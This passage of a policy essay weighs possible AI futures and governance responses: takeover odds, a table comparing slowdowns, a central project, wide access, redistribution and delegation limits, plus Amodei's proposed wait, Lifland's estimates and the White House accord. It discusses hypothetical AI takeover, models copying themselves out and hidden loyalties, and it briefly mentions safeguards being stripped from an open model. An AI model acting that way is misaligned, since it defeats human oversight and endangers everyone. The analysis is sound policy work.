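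The probability of disempowerment without a takeover depends more on definitions. Suppose 20 of the 30 percentage points represent futures in which a dozen people control all the AI. Someone who thinks humans are still in charge in those futures would use 10% instead of 30%, which would lower the probability of survival without influence from 39% to 23%. Both estimates would describe the same expected future, so no experiment could show which was right.

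The invented inputs also give much worse odds than most researchers do. They total 44%, which is higher than even the summit attendees' mean of 34%. Getting the AI Impacts median of 5% would require something like a 2% chance of takeover and a 3% chance of disempowerment without takeover. Some researchers may be that confident that people will keep their influence. Others may have considered only machines that kill people, or decided that a comfortable loss of influence isn't severe.

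A survey could measure how likely people think each outcome is by describing a few futures, including one in which everyone lives well but can't replace the AI that governs them, and asking people to divide 100% among those futures. AI Impacts already uses this format for its question about good and bad results. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be easier to compare because everyone would be judging the same outcomes.

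## Where the outcomes call for different policies today

Governments that prepare for only one of the seven outcomes may adopt a policy that makes another more likely. The table compares five policies. Slower development would hold back the strongest AI systems everywhere or nearly everywhere. A central project would move all work on these systems into one guarded institution under government control. Wide access would let anyone buy or download them. Early redistribution would give people money or assets before their wages fall. Limits on delegation would reserve some decisions and posts for people. "Helps" means that a policy makes a bad outcome less likely or less harmful or, in the first row, makes a good outcome more likely.

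| Outcome | Slower development | One central project | Wide access | Early redistribution | Limits on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans become superintelligent | Helps | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Does nothing |
| A benevolent AI rules | Helps | Harms | Helps | Does nothing | Helps |
| A misaligned AI keeps some humans | Helps | Helps | Harms | Does nothing | Helps |
| Survivors hold out in bunkers | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Does nothing | Helps |
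| People live on payments | Helps | Mixed | Does nothing | Helps | Mixed |
| Institutions stop needing people | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Helps |
| A few people control the AI | Mixed | Harms | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The entries are judgments, and many of the mixed ones depend on how a government carries out the policy. A slowdown protects against power concentration if it binds everyone, but if it exempts a military program, that program gains the lead. Redistribution is mixed where institutions stop needing people, because payments prevent poverty but make people more dependent on the government. Redistribution does nothing against a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to respect anybody's property.

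Slower development and limits on delegation do best in the table, but it doesn't show what people would give up for them. During a slowdown, people die of diseases that AI might have cured, which is why short waits are mostly best in Bostrom's timing model. A country that limits delegation by itself may fall behind countries that don't. The sharpest conflict is between a central project and wide access, since there is no outcome for which both help.

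### A ban, a wait or neither

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, so they want the whole world to stop trying to build one. They want governments to gather the most advanced chips where international inspectors can monitor them, and suggest that nobody should own more than about eight outside such monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI, because it would let people do more each year with the few chips they were still allowed. Under their proposal, governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data center by force.

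Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He first called for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while promising that "progress will still seem fast". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely.

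Amodei's November plan outlines a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.

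In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates how much time the wait would gain. He projects that applying the rule to every improved model from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

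The delay is shorter than the wait because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. In a 75-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose 25 days. Over six generations, they lose about five months, although the waits total about fifteen months.

How much a few months' delay would help depends on how quickly safety improves. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, five more months reduce it only to about 48%. If it falls by 70% a year, as Bostrom assumed for the first months after AGI exists, they reduce it to about 30%. Amodei's wait would therefore do the most good if researchers could learn quickly from the new model during that time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such rapid progress, so in their view the wait would only postpone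 the catastrophe.

Anthropic has so far promised much less than Amodei recommends. It will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). But other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it, delaying the automation of white-collar work by about four weeks.

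Häggström originally compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September proposal was like slowing down to 50. After the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He thinks the driver has to stop. His comparison assumes that nobody in the car can see the edge, whereas Amodei relies on tests and inspectors to find it in time, which is a demanding task. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still so immature.

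Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, while keeping export controls on chips.

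The US government has shown little interest in slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The two countries have taken a small step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. They could use it to warn each other, but a ban would also require each country to open its data centers to inspectors.

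### One guarded project or several developers

A single project would have no rival to beat, so it could stop when a test went badly. It would also be easier to guard against thieves, spies, and an AI trying to copy itself out. But whoever controlled the project would control the only strong AI in the world, and nobody else would have a system capable of resisting it.

To see how these effects could trade off, suppose that five rival developers would each have an independent 5% chance of building an AI that takes over, while a single careful project would have a 5% chance in total. If no AI takes over, a few people seize power permanently in 4% of cases with five developers and 24% with one project. A takeover kills everyone a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt estimated. The other numbers are invented.

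| Result | Five developers | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Survival without influence | 20% | 27% |
| People keep their influence | 74% | 72% |

Someone who worries only about extinction should choose the single project, while someone who wants people to keep their influence should slightly prefer the five developers. But assuming that the developers fail independently exaggerates the danger of having five. They use similar methods and hire from the same group of researchers, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they all succeeded or failed together, the risk of takeover would be 5% in both columns, and having five developers would not raise the risk of extinction.

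Letting everyone have the strongest models would do the most to counter power concentration, but it is also dangerous. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes how a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained a language model that anyone could download. The retraining cost a few hundred dollars, and the model then gave far more help with making pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Nielsen expects many organizations, including armies, to build versions with weak safeguards or none. If people can use a model only through its developer, access is easier to withdraw, but the developer decides who gets it.

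Even a slowdown raises the question of who controls it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. A leader who asks everyone to slow down may be sincere and still benefit if the slowdown makes it harder for others to catch up.

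Public authority would answer part of Karpf's objection, but it could also concentrate power. A government that could block every private model and exempt its own would have something close to a central project. Amodei wants decisions to block models to follow a defined administrative process, so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. The process would protect people better if it also covered military systems and a court could overrule the officials in charge. A global ban would avoid the problem as long as everybody obeyed it, because nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse, but a government that broke the ban and built one would have no competitors.

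### Rules that outlast bargaining power

People have the most bargaining power while employers and armies still need them, so they have reason to get guarantees in writing early. But they also know least at that stage about what the guarantees should contain.

Constitutions have used bans on amendment to protect both good and bad policies. In 1949, four years after the Nazi dictatorship ended, West Germany adopted a constitution that barred any amendment removing its protections for human dignity and democratic government. The US Constitution of 1787 protected the slave trade in the same way. It prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and did not allow that rule to be amended before then.

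With AI, a firm rule might reserve some kinds of work for people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but object to keeping present arrangements for their own sake. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. A permanent rule that only people may drive would lead to more road deaths every year and give drivers hardly any say over their government.

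A rule that only people may serve as riot police is different, because officers who refuse to shoot can stop a government. It is therefore safer to make rules permanent if they protect people's ability to refuse orders, vote or replace those in charge, and to let other rules about particular jobs expire unless lawmakers renew them. The line is not always clear, since judges do a job that AI might one day do better but can also rule against the government.

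Income guarantees are harder to design than they look. Suppose a law promises every adult $20,000 a year when output per person is $80,000. If output per person then grows by 20% a year, the payment will fall from a quarter of output per person to about a tenth of a percent after thirty years. People could still buy what $20,000 buys now, but they would have almost no economic influence. Guaranteeing a share of output would avoid this, but setting the share too high before AI had produced much could discourage investment, and people would fight hard against reducing it. Lawmakers could instead adopt a fixed schedule that raises the share as wages fall, and require a large majority to reduce it.

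### What is in force or promised

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. In a comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

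On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's name does not limit it to machines far more capable than people. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

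The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each has to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

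Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* considers strong legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need the president's signature. One dispute will be over whether federal law should override the laws of the states, which have done most of the regulating so far. Lotz notes that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A federal law that overrode state laws could weaken protection in states with stricter rules.

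| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| California's reporting law | In force | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December | Unsafe models |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | AI that improves itself too fast to control |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Request to the US government | AI research that speeds up beyond human control |
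| Amodei's plan | Outline of a possible law | Misuse and loss of control |

Nearly all of these measures are meant to prevent a takeover or a catastrophe, the dangers that could lead to the zoo and the bunker. They might also give people more time to improve their own minds. Auditors could reduce the risk that a few people seize power, but only if they also looked for hidden loyalties. None of the measures gives people an income if their wages collapse.

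### Loss of influence without a takeover

None of these measures covers gradual disempowerment either. Suppose every company keeps every promise, and its auditor correctly confirms that the model is honest, does what its users ask and can't escape. If a city lets this model draft its budgets, its staff can still forget how to write them, and examining the model could not reveal that loss of skill. Slower development would give the council longer to notice, but nobody has promised to check whether the city could still take the job back.

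The AI companies do talk about the danger. In November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for a superintelligence. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions. Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

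Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that greater efficiency or security would never justify giving up self-determination, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Castro distinguishes between letting machines govern and letting them do more of people's current work and analysis. The companies' leaders publicly reject government by machines while selling AI to do more of this work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that handing over the work can gradually lead to machines governing. Anthropic has already handed over much of its own work, with Claude writing more than 90% of the company's code in September.

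### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that AI capabilities will transform society as fast as many AI executives and their critics expect. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but are nothing like a new species. In November 2026, the three wrote that they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects. For example, an AI might discover a drug in a week, but clinical trials would still take years.

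They want to reform institutions as well as rely on them, for instance by finding safe ways to speed up those trials. They consider alignment only one of many defenses and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm. If they are right, the exact length of Amodei's wait matters less than whether hospitals, courts and power companies can cope with the AI already available.

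Their evidence is better for some tasks than for others. They tested AI agents on open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. But in November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. An AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper by itself.

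Slow institutions also delay benefits more reliably than they delay harm. A hospital can't use a new drug until regulators approve it, but a terrorist doesn't need approval to use a new virus. Nielsen similarly warns that defenses against new threats often depend on whole societies acting together, which happens only as fast as institutions change. Institutions are slow partly because people need time to read, discuss and object, so reforms that remove those steps to save time could also remove people's influence.

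### What helps under most outcomes

Resilience is worth funding under most of the seven outcomes. Nielsen compares it to fire safety, on which the United States spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. People build with materials that burn less easily, install alarms and enforce fire codes rather than relying on safe matches. The same approach to AI would include cleaner indoor air, more secure software, and stores of food, which would do more good than new refuges. It would help against terrorists and failed takeovers, and would make it harder for a small group to coerce everyone else with threats. It would not stop a superintelligence that already controlled the defenses.

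Governments could also develop the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for, even before they agree on when to use them. Inspectors who can verify how many chips a data center uses, and for what, could enforce Amodei's wait, Lifland's pause or a complete ban. Several countries should run the inspections together, because a government that controlled them alone could use them to hold back everyone else.

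The auditors due to start work under the accord could check models for hidden loyalties as well as safety. When a ministry or an army receives a model, someone should also assess how long it could manage without the model. The customer should include this assessment in its own contract and budget, since an AI company has little reason to raise the question.

Public bodies could practice working without AI, as hospitals already practice for power cuts. For one week a year, a city could run its water supply, pay its staff and decide permits without its usual AI systems. The exercise would waste some money if nothing ever went wrong. But the skills would be useful after a cyberattack or a failed takeover, and they would let people withdraw power from a benevolent AI or an unresponsive ministry while they still could. A council or hospital board can often order such an exercise without a new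 law.
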